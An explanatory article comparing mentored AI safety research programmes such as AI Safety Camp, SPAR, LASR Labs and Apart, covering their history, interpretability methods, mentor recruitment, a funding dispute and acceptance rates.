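# AI Safety Camp, SPAR, LASR Labs and the Apart fellowship: mentored interpretability research for newcomers

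## The programmes and the research they host

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The field has long had more people who want to work in it than researchers with time to train them. Since 2018, several programmes have tried to work around this shortage, including AI Safety Camp, SPAR, LASR Labs and Apart Research's fellowship. In these programmes, newcomers, often students or software engineers, generally join a small team and spend a few months on one project, guided by someone with more research experience. The team is expected to produce something by the end, usually a paper or a long blog post. All four programmes have hosted projects in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

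SPAR, like most of the field, calls the person who guides a project a "mentor", and LASR Labs uses "supervisor". AI Safety Camp has "project leads", who propose a project and then work on it alongside the team.

### Where the four programmes came from

AI Safety Camp is the oldest of the four programmes. In November 2017 Linda Linsefors went to the Effective Altruism Global conference in London to find other AI safety researchers to work with, and left with a vague plan to rent a venue and invite people to try doing research together. Tom McGrath, Remmelt Ellen, Nandi Schoots and David Kristoffersson joined her as volunteers. According to AI Safety Camp's account of that first year, they planned a small pilot for April 2018 in a twelve-person flat in Gran Canaria, but 32 people applied, so they booked a whole hostel. Participants proposed topics, formed five teams around the popular ones,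 prepared online for about six weeks and then spent ten days on the research in person. The second camp, which AI Safety Camp (2018) advertised for Prague that October, followed the same pattern, with seven weeks of online study before the ten days in person.

Little of that format remains. The 11th edition ran online from January to April 2026, and participants applied to join projects that the organisers had already selected. The subject matter has also broadened. The 27 projects listed for that edition include a YouTube channel on the risk of losing control of AI and a simulated market in computing permits, and at least two are clearly about the insides of models. Ellen is still there. According to AI Safety Camp's organisers, he coordinates the projects that aim to stop or pause AI development, while a colleague looks after the conceptual and technical research. *AI Research & AI Safety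 Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a directory of entry routes into the field, gives 13 to 29 November 2026 as the window for people who want to join a team in the next edition, the 12th.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, began in spring 2023, five years after the camp. ("Alignment" is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend.) The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students, a group at UC Berkeley, brought 12 researchers and 38 participants together on about a dozen projects, and took the programme's name and much of its method from one at Stanford. According to SPAR (2023), university groups had a standard introductory course but nothing comparable for strong students who had finished one, and groups that tried to run research alone kept running short of organisers and mentors. SPAR was meant to help by pooling both across universities. The first batch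 included interpretability projects. Joe Benton of Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, offered one on how networks store many sparse features at once, and Nora Belrose, then at the research organisation FAR AI, offered one on finding features that track truth in language models.

SPAR lists groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford as joint organisers of a later round. Kairos, a new organisation that runs projects to bring people into AI safety, took SPAR over from the spring 2025 round. The programme is now remote and part-time, and lasts three months. Kairos counted 80 projects and 309 participants in 55 countries for autumn 2025. SPAR announced more than 130 projects for the following round, from 16 February to 16 May 2026, and added biosecurity as a subject. SPAR still names interpretability among its fields in its short description of itself, alongside security and policy.

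LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) is the only one of the four programmes that is full-time and in person. It was previously called AI Safety Hub Labs, according to its call for applications for a round from July to September 2024 (LASR Labs, 2024). In summer 2023, under the old name, five groups of three to five people worked unpaid for 12 weeks, either part-time or full-time (AI Safety Hub, 2023). The programme is now run by Arcadia Impact, which has several schemes for moving people into AI safety careers. Participants work from the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office they share with established research groups. The next round lasts 13 weeks, from 11 January to 9 April 2027. In the first week, participants read and criticise a handful of candidate projects and state their preferences, and the organisers then match them into teams of three or four. Each team must spend the other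 12 weeks working towards a paper, a requirement that LASR Labs presents as its main difference from programmes built around individual mentorship or open-ended exploration.

Apart Research has run weekend hackathons since November 2022, originally under the name Alignment Jams. Anyone can form a team and submit a small piece of research by Sunday night. At first, promising teams could then enter Apart Lab, an online fellowship that Apart Research described in an early funding proposal as lasting three to six months. Esben Kran and Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier led the organisation at that time. In late 2024 Apart added an intermediate stage, the Studio, in which teams have four to six weeks to turn their hackathon idea into a research proposal. Apart may then invite the teams whose proposals fit best to the fellowship, according to its *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*, and the fellowship now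 takes four to six months. By November 2025 Apart Research had counted more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons, and 105 fellows.

An Apart fellow has usually arrived with their own idea, while a SPAR participant picks a mentor's. But Apart has begun to offer mentor-led projects too. In 2026 it and a partner, Atlas Computing, advertised part-time places on such projects, with a deadline of 31 May (Apart Research, *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship*). That round was about specifying and checking software, so anyone who wants to do interpretability with Apart should look at a round's theme first.

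### What an interpretability project involves

A small language model given "The keys to the cabinet" should predict "are" as the next word, because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun is singular. If the model gets this right, participants in an interpretability project would try to find out how.

As the model reads, each of its layers represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations. These numbers presumably encode that the subject is plural. A property of the input that a network represents in this way is called a feature. Each list of numbers can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and a feature is often a direction in that space, so that plural subjects lie further along one particular line than singular ones do.

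A linear probe is the easiest way to look for it. The researcher records the activations for a few thousand sentences, labels each sentence singular or plural, and fits a simple classifier, which multiplies every activation by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. If the classifier works on sentences it was not trained on, the activations contain the information. The model may still not use it, since a network can carry plenty of information that never affects its output. Many weak interpretability results come from forgetting this.

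Ablation tests whether the model uses a component. The researcher removes the component's output, or replaces it with what the same component produces for "The key to the cabinet", and sees whether the model now prefers "is". If nothing changes, the component probably did not matter here, although another component sometimes takes over its job. Repeated tests may reveal a small set of connected components, called a circuit. For example, one component might detect whether the noun is singular or plural, and another might carry that information to the verb's position. In steering, the researcher adds the "plural" direction to the activations while the model reads "The key to the cabinet". If the model then writes "are", the direction has some control over the behaviour.

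All of this assumes that the researcher knew to look for plurality. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to do without that. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a large set that it also has to learn:

activations ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here the d's are the directions, and nearly all of the f's are zero for any given word. Each unit of the autoencoder, with its own f and d, is called a latent. The researcher reads the passages where a latent is active and tries to say what they have in common. A latent might respond only to plural subjects, to both plural subjects and French surnames, or only to plural subjects in recipes. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one feature, and testing whether it does has become its own line of research.

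In 2023 Nandi Schoots, by then a supervisor at AI Safety Hub Labs, guided a team that studied Contrast-Consistent Search. This method trains a probe to detect whether a sentence is true without using labelled data. It works from contrast pairs, which present the same statement once as true and once as false. The team found that a different training objective produces much the same probe. The new objective is to find a direction along which the midpoints of the pairs hardly vary while the two members of each pair lie far apart. This helps to explain what the original method detects. According to AI Safety Hub's summary, however, the team used labelled data to choose a setting in the new objective, whereas much of the original method's appeal was that it needed no labels.

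Four people could do this in 12 weeks because the materials are cheap. None of the experiments above requires training a large model. A researcher can use a small model whose weights are public, often on a single graphics processor, and a failed ablation takes up only minutes. Computing budgets can therefore be modest. AI Safety Camp's budget for its 12th edition allows up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing together. Much of the software is free. Apart Research publishes starter templates for interpretability work and tools for examining individual neurons. One project in the camp's 11th edition planned to use Neuronpedia, a public service that produces attribution graphs, which map which internal features influenced which others on the way to an answer. Its lead wanted language-model agents to search thousands of these graphs for recurring circuits, since nobody could do it by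 hand. Another project, on when probes fail, asked for minimal background knowledge. Newcomers can also make progress quickly. Alex Foote's project from an Apart interpretability hackathon became a publication at ICLR 2023, a major machine-learning conference, with Foote as lead author.

The advantage shrinks as models get bigger. Another of the 2023 teams in London studied how reinforcement learning (training by reward) changes which features a language model relies on. Its largest model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and the team said it was not clear how the results would carry over to larger and more capable models. This limitation is especially serious for safety work. Subject-verb agreement can be studied in very small models, but a model's ability to notice that it is being tested, one of the topics on LASR's current list, is much harder to study in a model the size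 of GPT-2. Large models with public weights exist, but recording their activations at scale, or training a new sparse autoencoder on them, takes hardware that few volunteers have. Outsiders usually cannot see the activations of the strongest commercial models at all. A part-time team can do a lot with what a better-equipped group has released, but it is limited to the questions that release allows it to study.

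Cheap computing also doesn't help with choosing a question. LASR Labs spends its first week on this, reasoning that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter. Beginners can run an ablation long before they can tell whether it was worth running, and helping them judge that is a large part of a mentor's job.

### MATS and MARS

People usually compare the other programmes with MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). Larkin describes it as a 12-week full-time programme in Berkeley or London under a mentor from a major laboratory, with an optional extension of six to twelve months; the winter 2027 cohort starts on 19 January. MATS (2026) prefers people to attend in person and allows remote participation only for exceptional candidates, case by case. SPAR's founders defined their programme partly by contrast with MATS. They wrote in 2023 that MATS set very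 high standards for mentors, and they thought that graduate students and some of MATS's own participants could guide undergraduates well. AI Safety Camp accepts a past place at MATS as sufficient research experience for leading a project. MATS therefore competes with the other programmes for applicants but also supplies them with mentors, which makes their results hard to compare, because some of what the part-time programmes achieve depends on people MATS has already trained. Larkin calls MATS the largest technical programme, while Kairos says the largest is SPAR, which takes far more people for far fewer hours each.

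MARS, the Mentorship for Alignment Researchers, falls between the remote and the residential programmes. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub, which runs it, was founded in September 2022 and included supervised group projects among its early activities. For 2026, Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Summer research fellowship for computer science students* (2026) offered more than 20 projects across several disciplines. Participants would fly to the United Kingdom for a "sprint week" in July and continue remotely through September. The first AI Safety Camp instead held its in-person meeting at the end. Meeting first lets a MARS team get to know one another before months of video calls, but they have no results yet to discuss in person.

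The latest rounds found as of December 2026 were these:

| Programme | Format | Place | Length | Latest round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Team projects under a project lead | Online | 3 months (11th edition) | 12th edition; team applications 13–29 November 2026 |
| SPAR | Part-time, with a mentor | Remote | 3 months | 16 February – 16 May 2026 |
| LASR Labs | Full-time, teams of 3–4 | London | 13 weeks | 11 January – 9 April 2027 |
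| Apart Research | Hackathon, then Studio, then fellowship | Mostly remote | A weekend; 4–6 weeks; 4–6 months | Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship; applications to 31 May 2026 |
| MATS | Full-time, with a mentor | Berkeley and London | 12 weeks, extension possible | From 19 January 2027 |
| MARS | One week in person, then remote | United Kingdom, then anywhere | July to September | Summer 2026 |

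## Where the projects and mentors come from

These programmes tend to have too few projects and mentors for the number of people who apply. After one round of AI Safety Camp, Victor Levoso set up a chat server for people who wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability and had not got a place. Levoso reported that 46 people had made one project their first choice: a study of how transformers (the type of network behind most language models) carry out a search. Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organisers, had told Levoso that a lack of project proposals was one of the main bottlenecks. Demand is at least as high at SPAR, where one project drew 249 applications in autumn 2025, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*.

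### AI Safety Camp's open call

AI Safety Camp set a fairly low bar for leading a research project in its 2026 edition. Anyone qualified who was at least a year into a PhD or had finished an AI safety research programme or a research internship at an AI safety organisation, and other research experience could also count. A participant in one edition could therefore lead a team in the next. Campaigning projects had a separate requirement, so someone who wanted to organise tech workers, for example, needed organising experience or a solid plan for recruiting teammates who had it. Leads could borrow an idea if they understood it and credited its source.

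AI Safety Camp screens projects mostly on their written plans. Using the camp's template, prospective leads explain how success would reduce the risk from advanced AI, and what would have to be true of AI or society for that to work. They set out the steps, starting with the first, and describe what could go wrong and how they would respond. They also describe the most and least ambitious versions of the project, so the team still has something to finish if the first month goes badly. Leads must name the output, consider whether the project could make the world worse, and list the skills they want in the team, which normally has three to five people including the lead. The camp publishes the final plans, and applicants use them to choose among projects.

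Applicants for the 2026 edition had three weeks after the deadline to revise their proposals in response to comments from the organisers, former leads and a few other trusted people. Everyone who applied on time could have at least one call with an organiser. The organisers judge only the revised version, which is fair to people who have never written a research plan and shows how applicants respond to criticism. But some of the quality of the final plan comes from the people who commented on it, and most of them will not be on the team when experiments fail.

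AI Safety Camp gave its criteria for choosing projects in the call for its 2025 edition. The organisers look first at a project's theory of change, its explanation of how the work would make the world safer. They ask whether a remote team could carry out the plan in three months, and whether the lead has the skills, commitment and time to follow through. They also consider what harm the project might do. The most common worry is that it will speed up AI capabilities, and the organisers reject any project they think would do more for capabilities than for safety. This worry also applies to interpretability projects, because understanding how a model does something may help people improve the model's ability to do it.

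AI Safety Camp accepts a wide range of projects. On the site for its *11th edition*, the organisers say that every project has a plausible theory of change under some reasonable assumptions, and tell readers to decide for themselves which projects they believe in. Those assumptions conflict, since some project leads think that aligning an AI with a person's wishes is not too hard, while others think that keeping a fully autonomous AI safe is impossible. One outside group can also supply several projects, as Groundless did with three tracks in 2026.

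The camp screens leads lightly, but every lead must take an active part in the project and spend at least ten hours a week on the camp, the same as a team member. Funding now limits the camp's size as well as the number of proposals. In its funding appeal for the 11th edition, AI Safety Camp expected to host 40 projects if it could pay stipends, partly because stipends would reduce the load on the organisers. It had no money for stipends when it called for leads, and it ended up with 27 public projects.

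### SPAR's mentors

SPAR puts more weight on the mentor's record. For spring 2026, it typically looked for mentors with the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or someone who had been through MATS. The record also determines what a mentor may propose. Senior graduate students, academics and professionals at AI labs can propose anything within SPAR's subjects. Junior graduate students and MATS scholars have to stay close to their existing research, and anyone else needs clear credentials for the particular project. Undergraduates can mentor only in exceptional cases. SPAR also adjusts how rigorous a proposal must be to the proposer's experience, according to an older page for mentors.

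None of this measures whether someone can supervise. In its call for autumn 2025, SPAR invited graduate students, academics, independent researchers and others to mentor. It did not require mentoring experience and offered guidance to first-time mentors, so a participant may well be a mentor's first student.

Mentors write the application questions, choose the participants and decide how many to take. They can take nobody and cancel the project, so they risk only the time spent writing the proposal. SPAR recommends that mentors take only as many people as they can supervise at the level they promised. They may run several projects at once, so the number of projects doesn't show how many mentors there are. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, and Charles Martinet, who works on AI governance, mentored six of them.

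SPAR grew from about a dozen projects in spring 2023 to 46 in spring 2025, more than 80 that autumn and 137 in spring 2026. According to SPAR, the spring 2026 round was about 50% larger than the one before (the published counts suggest somewhat more), and the bar for mentors had not changed. The claim about the bar is easier to believe because some of the growth did not require many more technical mentors. Biosecurity was new that spring and brought 11 projects, while policy and governance went from just over 30 to about 45. In January 2026, SPAR expected to hold no further round until the autumn.

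The announcement counted 18 projects in mechanistic interpretability, and 19 of the 137 on the full list have that label. Six of those 19 have a single mentor whom SPAR lists only as independent, compared with two of the other 118. This is consistent with the cost of the experiments, which a researcher can afford without an employer. Newcomers who want to do interpretability are therefore more likely to meet a mentor without an institution, so it helps to look up what that person has published.

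Some mentors are former SPAR participants. At an earlier demo day, where teams present their work, SPAR listed Xavier Poncini as one of four people who had worked with Stefan Heimersheim on making a toy language model fully sparse. In spring 2026 Poncini was at the research organisation Simplex and offering a SPAR project on how language models represent beliefs about hidden states of the world.

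### LASR Labs and Apart Research

LASR Labs recruits its supervisors from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies advanced models), Apollo Research and leading British universities. It had six for winter 2026, including Heimersheim. This small pool is enough because LASR runs few teams and its own staff help manage them. LASR also restricts project topics more than AI Safety Camp does. Every project must address a concrete threat model, meaning a specific way advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

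LASR opened applications for its January 2027 round before it had named the supervisors, so people applied to the programme, whereas at SPAR or the camp they would have applied to a particular project. They have to trust LASR to find good supervisors, but they get a week of supported reading and debate before choosing a project. SPAR applicants usually have to choose alone, from a few paragraphs on a website.

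The programs share some supervisors. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute and Andrew Draganov have supervised at LASR, and both offered SPAR projects in spring 2026. Someone who cannot spend three months in London may still be able to work with a LASR supervisor through SPAR, though for far fewer hours a week.

At Apart Research, participants usually bring an idea from a hackathon. The team has already produced a small version of the project when Apart decides whether to take it further, while the organisers of AI Safety Camp may have only a document and a conversation to go on. A weekend's result is thin evidence, but it shows that the team can get the data and make the code run. The drawback is that ideas need to produce something within a weekend to do well at a hackathon. A question that needs a month of groundwork is unlikely to be taken further unless someone proposes it for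 one of the mentor-led projects that Apart has begun to offer.

### Two plans for reading circuits

In early 2026, Georg Lange at SPAR and Konstantinos Krampis at AI Safety Camp led similar projects that aimed to have AI agents read attribution graphs, which map how a model's features influence one another. People read these graphs slowly because a single one can have thousands of nodes.

Lange's previous SPAR team had built agents that explain single features. They used sparse autoencoders and cross-layer transcoders, a related kind of network that uses features from one layer to predict what later layers will compute. In the new project, agents would read a whole graph, pick out the important groups of connected features and describe what each group does. The project would produce explanations that people can follow, along with targeted experiments.

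The scope is plausible mainly because of the earlier work. The team starts with agents that already run, and explaining a circuit requires explaining its single features anyway. If whole graphs prove too hard, the team can fall back on circuits of five or ten features. Checking whether the agents are right will be harder. A language model can write a fluent account of almost any graph, and only an experiment can show whether that account is correct. Lange's summary mentions the experiments in two words, so an applicant would want to ask about them.

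AI Safety Camp published a more detailed summary from Krampis, who wanted to compare large numbers of graphs. The team would collect them automatically from Neuronpedia, varying the prompts systematically across tasks such as factual recall and arithmetic. It would simplify each graph to remove noise, look for patterns that recur in many contexts, and then intervene on the circuits it found to check that they affect what the model does. The output would be a library of circuits with evidence of what each one causes.

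Each step of this plan depends on the one before. If the simplification throws away the wrong connections, every pattern found afterwards is suspect, and the team may not notice until it starts to intervene. The interventions come last, so a team that is running late will be tempted to drop them. Some of the patterns in its library might then recur only because of how the software builds the graphs. The camp's question about the least ambitious version is useful here. To check whether the whole procedure works before building a library, the team could begin with two-digit addition, collect a few dozen graphs and test one recurring circuit by intervention within the first month.

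At SPAR, Sriram Balasubramanian of the University of Maryland proposed another project with agents that analyse circuits, this time to catch unsafe behaviour while a model is running. Neither programme lists overlap with other projects among its published criteria, so an open call can easily result in three teams working on the same problem in the same few months. This hardly matters for training, but it is somewhat wasteful as research unless the teams try their agents on the same graphs and compare the answers.

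SPAR's brief rules on scope require a project to fit into three months of part-time work, with a team that the mentor can comfortably supervise, and to have a clear theory of change for reducing catastrophic risk. The public summaries vary a lot. Rick Goldstein's is one sentence proposing low-level research to better understand one-layer networks. There may be a careful plan behind it, but an applicant cannot tell from this what the first week would involve. Anyone considering a SPAR project could borrow the camp's template and ask the mentor what the first step is and what would count as a result.

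### The dispute over AI Safety Camp's leads

In early 2024 AI Safety Camp was running out of money. Its ninth edition had 130 participants in 26 projects, and the organisers warned that it might be the last without new funding. In the comments under their appeal, a reviewer for the Long-Term Future Fund, which had given grants to earlier camps, explained a recommendation against funding the camp again.

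The reviewer assessed the leads and their teams for an upcoming edition, probably 2023, and was unexcited about almost all the leads and research directions. The fund could have supported only the promising teams, but there were too few of them. The reviewer still thought well of the fund's earlier grants to the camp. But the camp now relied more on its leads, who seemed markedly weaker than in past years, so past results were a poor guide to future ones. This reasoning holds if the reviewer judged the leads correctly. But part of the disagreement was about which research is worth doing. The organisers quoted an earlier private reply expressing little interest in most of the projects and in those meant to prevent uncontrollable AI. On that basis, a competent lead could be turned down because of the choice of project.

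Linsefors gave the fullest defence of the camp's approach in reply to a different commenter, who had compared the camp unfavourably with MATS. She argued that MATS gets the most out of a small number of well-known mentors, but leaves out dozens of other people who could mentor and hundreds who would be worth mentoring. In her view, programmes like MATS would be enough only if top talent were all that mattered and MATS never rejected anyone worth accepting. The camp's leads only have to propose a project, write a plan and carry it out with the team, which she considered much easier than general mentorship. They get help with their project in return, so the camp can recruit leads who are not well known.

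She openly said that she filtered lightly. She accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a theory of change that held under some consistent set of assumptions, and a tolerable risk of doing harm. She did this because the solution to alignment may be something nobody has thought of yet, and she did not think anyone could find it by curating ideas from the top down. She did insist that leads had really thought about AI risk and how their plan could help, and she discussed this with every lead whose project she accepted.

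This answers the comparison with MATS well, and one reader who at first found the criticism helpful later decided that the comparison was not very useful. It is a weaker answer to the fund's reviewer. An inexperienced lead with a good plan can probably keep a team working and teach it to run experiments. But it is hard to choose a question that deserves three months of work, and a light filter leaves most of that choice to the lead. Ten hours a week of the lead's time will not make up for a bad question. Linsefors replied that participants are adults who can read the plans and decide for themselves, but newcomers are the people least able to judge them. Her case is stronger if the camp exists mainly to let people find out whether they like research and can do it, because a mediocre question may serve that purpose nearly as well as a good one.

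A donor who had given the camp €5,000 viewed its quality differently. The donor had taken part two years earlier, when established mentors proposed the projects, and after a brief look found the 2024 projects no worse on average. The reviewer was probably looking at the 2023 edition, to which the donor had paid little attention, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. The donor also had reason to favor the camp, having started a line of research there that was still going at Apollo.

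The camp survived. MATS's pool of mentors is no longer very small, since its *Summer 2026* programme planned for 100 mentors and 120 fellows. Four people who led or co-led projects in the camp's 11th edition were also SPAR mentors that spring: Justin Shenk, Joël Christoph, Ihor Kendiukhov and Evan Harris. Shenk and Christoph each offered much the same subject in both programmes. So at least some of the camp's recent leads can pass a screening based on research record, although four people across 27 projects is not many. Linsefors has stepped back to an advisory role. For the 12th edition, AI Safety Camp intends to examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously in applications, which is roughly what the reviewer would have wanted.

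Researchers could test the reviewer's view with little work, because AI Safety Camp publishes its project plans before each edition and has published what each 2025 project produced. Independent researchers could read the 2025 plans without seeing the results and predict which projects would lead to something useful. A second group could rate the results without seeing the predictions. If the predictions matched the ratings, the camp could improve by rejecting its weakest proposals. If they barely matched, its light filter would be doing little harm. Showing the leads' names and backgrounds to only half of the first group would also show how much knowing a lead's record improves the predictions.

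Testing Linsefors's view requires different evidence, because the camp's defence is that most of its value comes from what participants learn. Someone would have to follow participants for a few years and compare those who had experienced leads with those who had novices. Experienced leads probably attract stronger applicants, so a simple comparison would overstate the benefit of having one. The camp could avoid this bias by drawing lots whenever two leads wanted the same applicant and the applicant was willing to join either. An edition has about 130 participants, and only some would be assigned by lot, so it would take several editions to detect anything but a large difference.

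## How participants are chosen

At SPAR and AI Safety Camp, the person who runs a project picks its participants. LASR Labs admits people before settling the projects, while Apart Research selects mostly on what a team produced in a weekend. These procedures test different things, so someone who does badly in one may do well in another.

### Applying to a SPAR mentor

SPAR applicants fill in one general form and then answer each mentor's questions. Mentors judge applications independently, so one may reject a person whom another accepts. They start reading before the deadline, so a popular project may be nearly full by the time a late application arrives.

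In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reported applying in the autumn 2025 round to five projects, two of which had no questions of their own. The forms took about eight hours. Two mentors then held 30-minute interviews, mainly about the project and the written answers. Afterwards, yeedrag received an email rejection from every project. Both mentors were surprised and got in touch. There had been some misunderstanding about how selection worked, which was corrected by Kairos, the organisation that runs SPAR. This is a single case, but when dozens of mentors each make their own decisions, some will misread the system. Anyone who gets a blanket rejection after a good interview should probably write to the mentor.

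The written answers test whether an applicant can think about the particular project. SPAR advises applicants to explain why they would run any experiment they propose, what data they expect and how they would interpret the result. On a project about linear probes, for example, a mentor would learn more from an applicant who points out that a probe may find information the model never uses, and suggests an ablation to check, than from one who lists courses.

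Application essays have become easier to fake. *MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned analysis of admissions at MATS, found that the process was implicitly penalising text that a detector flagged as AI-written. It recommended an explicit policy, which would be fairer and would deter applicants from submitting AI-written text. SPAR's interviews also help, because applicants who did not write their answers will struggle to defend them for half an hour.

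SPAR does not require research experience, and many of its past participants had none. But prior experience can still decide who is chosen, because mentors often want a very specific skill, such as fine-tuning models or working in a particular programming language. Mentors also commit only two to ten hours a week and want their project to succeed, so they have good reason to choose someone who can already do the work over someone who would learn more from it.

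### Joining a team at AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp's applicants read the published plans and say which projects they want to join. The project leads then review the applications and choose their own teams. According to the camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, applications are open in November, and leads interview people and make their choices in December. Two staff ran the whole ninth edition, which had 159 participants by the organisers' final count (their earlier funding appeal had given 130), so they could hardly have interviewed everyone themselves.

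Leads look for different things depending on the project. In the 11th edition, the lead of a rather philosophical project warned that the proposal had an unusual style and told readers that finding it engaging was a good sign that they should apply. This is an efficient way to find people who will enjoy the work, but it also tends to produce a team that agrees with the lead from the start and may be slow to notice if the premise is wrong.

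Leads work with the people they choose, so a bad choice affects them. But many have probably never selected a team before, and nobody else checks their judgement of applicants.

A program with low entry requirements can still attract people who know the field. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an outside observer's account of an earlier edition, describes participants who knew a lot about AI safety and had good machine-learning skills. Many had been thinking about alignment for one to three years and wanted to try something more serious. They lacked research experience, which the camp offers.

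### LASR's test and interview

LASR Labs closed applications for its January 2027 round on 20 September and planned to send offers in November, after a skills assessment and an interview. It has no fixed experience requirement. Past participants include undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and people with PhDs in chemistry or physics who had never worked on AI safety.

The assessment yeedrag took was a two-hour online test with ten multiple-choice questions on basic machine learning, one general programming problem and two programming problems on older statistical methods. The topics included principal component analysis (finding the directions along which data varies most), support vector machines (a type of classifier) and the F1 score (a measure of how well a classifier avoids both misses and false alarms). The applicant was shocked at how basic the material was and guessed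 many of the multiple-choice answers, but still scored 544 out of 600 and got an interview.

This material is more relevant to interpretability than it looks, because researchers use principal component analysis to look for directions in a model's activations, and a linear probe is a simple, older kind of classifier. But the test favours people who have taken a statistics course recently and write code quickly under pressure. It also doesn't measure whether someone can tell a good research question from a bad one, so the interview has to cover that.

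A test at least lets LASR compare all applicants on the same questions, which SPAR and the camp cannot do. It is less clear how much the score should count. MATS also uses a programming test, and yeedrag knew people who got in with 480 or 500 points out of 600, while most people with full marks did not.

The same applicant disliked having to accept a place before knowing what the projects would be. Someone set on mechanistic interpretability risks being matched to a team that evaluates models from the outside. This matters less to people who want to get into research but have not settled on a subject.

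### Apart's weekends

Apart Research selects participants on their research output at every stage, from hackathon to Studio to fellowship. Apart calls this "a funnel with a wide entry and a narrow exit" and considers letting people go after a weekend or a Studio part of the design. In late 2025 it also had more qualified applicants than it could afford to support, so a team that goes no further may still have done good work.

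Of the four programmes, Apart collects the most direct evidence of what people can do. Someone with no relevant degree can compete on the same terms as a doctoral student. Philip Quirke, for example, was an IT professional with no AI experience before he worked with Apart.

Participants do not compete on quite equal terms, however. People with small children or weekend shifts may never have the 48 free hours. Prior experience also helps, because people who have already used the software for recording a model's activations can start on Friday evening, while a newcomer may spend Saturday installing it. Apart judges the team's report, so a weaker participant can look better than a stronger one because of their teammates.

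### What SPAR's acceptance rates mean

In autumn 2025, SPAR accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. These are the shares of people who got into at least one project, so the share of applications that succeeded must have been much lower.

To see how much lower, suppose that every application had the same chance *p* of success, whatever happened to the others. Someone who sends *n* applications then fails everywhere with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and gets in somewhere with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With the midpoint of each range as *n*, SPAR's figures give a value for *p*:

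| Applications | Accepted somewhere | Midpoint | Implied chance per application | Expected rate if every chance were 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% | 1.5 | 9% | 7% |
| 3–5 | 20% | 4 | 5% | 19% |
| 6–10 | 33% | 8 | 5% | 34% |

A flat 5% chance per application gives almost exactly the figures in the second and third rows. So the rise from 13% to 33% mostly reflects more tries, and there is no sign that people who apply widely write better applications. If anything, people who sent only one or two applications did better with each. Perhaps they chose projects that suited them closely, or had more time for each answer.

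The figures do not show that one more application adds about four percentage points to anyone's chances. The acceptance rate among people who sent eight applications would also be 33% if a third of them were so strong that some mentor was bound to take them and the rest had no chance anywhere. A ninth application would then make no difference to any of them. The truth is presumably somewhere between these two cases, since mentors who read the same CV will often reach the same verdict. A commenter on *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship*, a post by the organisers of another programme, expected a few applicants to have a good chance and most to have almost none. The organisers had already warned that an applicant is not a random draw from the pool.

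Competition also varies by project. The most popular one that autumn had 249 applications and the least popular had five. Kairos counted 309 participants in 80 projects, or just under four each. If the most popular project took four people, it accepted fewer than 2% of its applicants. If the least popular also had four places, it would have accepted four of its five applicants, unless the mentor preferred to leave places empty. One application to a less popular project may therefore give a better chance of a place than several to famous mentors. The mentor may also read it more closely, since spending ten minutes on each of 249 applications would take more than 40 hours. SPAR marks the less popular projects with a badge, although it warns that they can fill up quickly once the badge draws attention.

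Applying to several projects is still sensible for one person, since each extra application takes perhaps an hour or two. But mentors decide how many places there are, so if everyone applied to twice as many projects, mentors would have more to read and each application would be less likely to succeed, though a few neglected projects might fill up.

SPAR's rates may also have changed since then. In a job advertisement, Kairos reported that applications had doubled with every round it had run. If they doubled again between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, the typical applicant's chances fell a little, because the number of projects grew only from 80 to more than 130.

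### Numbers for the other programmes

The 18% overall acceptance rate that yeedrag gave for SPAR had no source, but it fits the published figures. At that rate, 309 participants would mean about 1,700 applicants if nearly everyone who got an offer accepted it.

AI Safety Camp's organisers counted 251 participants in 74 teams over the first eight editions, but this doesn't show how many people they turned away. For one popular interpretability project, Levoso's search project, 46 people made it their first choice. A team with four places could have taken fewer than one in eleven of them.

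LASR Labs does not give the number of applicants or places in its call for applications. It had six supervisors in winter 2026, so if each guided one team of three or four, there were about 20 places.

Apart's 105 fellows are about 2% of its more than 5,000 hackathon participants, but this is not an acceptance rate. Participants had submitted 485 reports by November 2025. Assuming four people to a team, fewer than 2,000 participants submitted one, and many of those may not have wanted a fellowship. Some fellows also joined before the Studio existed. Since December 2024, 45 hackathon participants have gone through the Studio, but Apart does not say how many wanted to.

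Even with complete figures, acceptance rates would be a poor way to rank these programmes. A part-time online programme attracts people who are merely curious, while one that requires three months in London deters most of them from applying. Rates also predict individual results only loosely. One applicant, yeedrag, got an offer from ERA, a paid fellowship thought to accept about 1% of applicants, but was turned down by MARS, which is unpaid and mostly online.

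People in the field do not agree on the order either. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 post, sorts programmes by how ready an applicant should be. It puts SPAR, LASR Labs and AI Safety Camp on the same level as ERA, and Apart's hackathons below them, among things that anyone can start this week. A commenter called it "wild" to put SPAR and the camp alongside ERA, and would have separated part-time unpaid programmes from full-time paid ones. That division is more useful to someone deciding where to apply, because it reflects what people must give up to take part.

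### The argument over a low bar

In the 2024 dispute over the camp's funding, Linsefors agreed that its participants were less talented on average than those at MATS. She said this was deliberate, because the camp wanted to give as many people as possible a chance to try the work. She argued that its lower bar also let in people whom more selective programmes were missing, and pointed out that some camp participants later got into MATS. Another commenter added that programmes like MATS ask applicants about previous research, so somebody has to offer people their first project.

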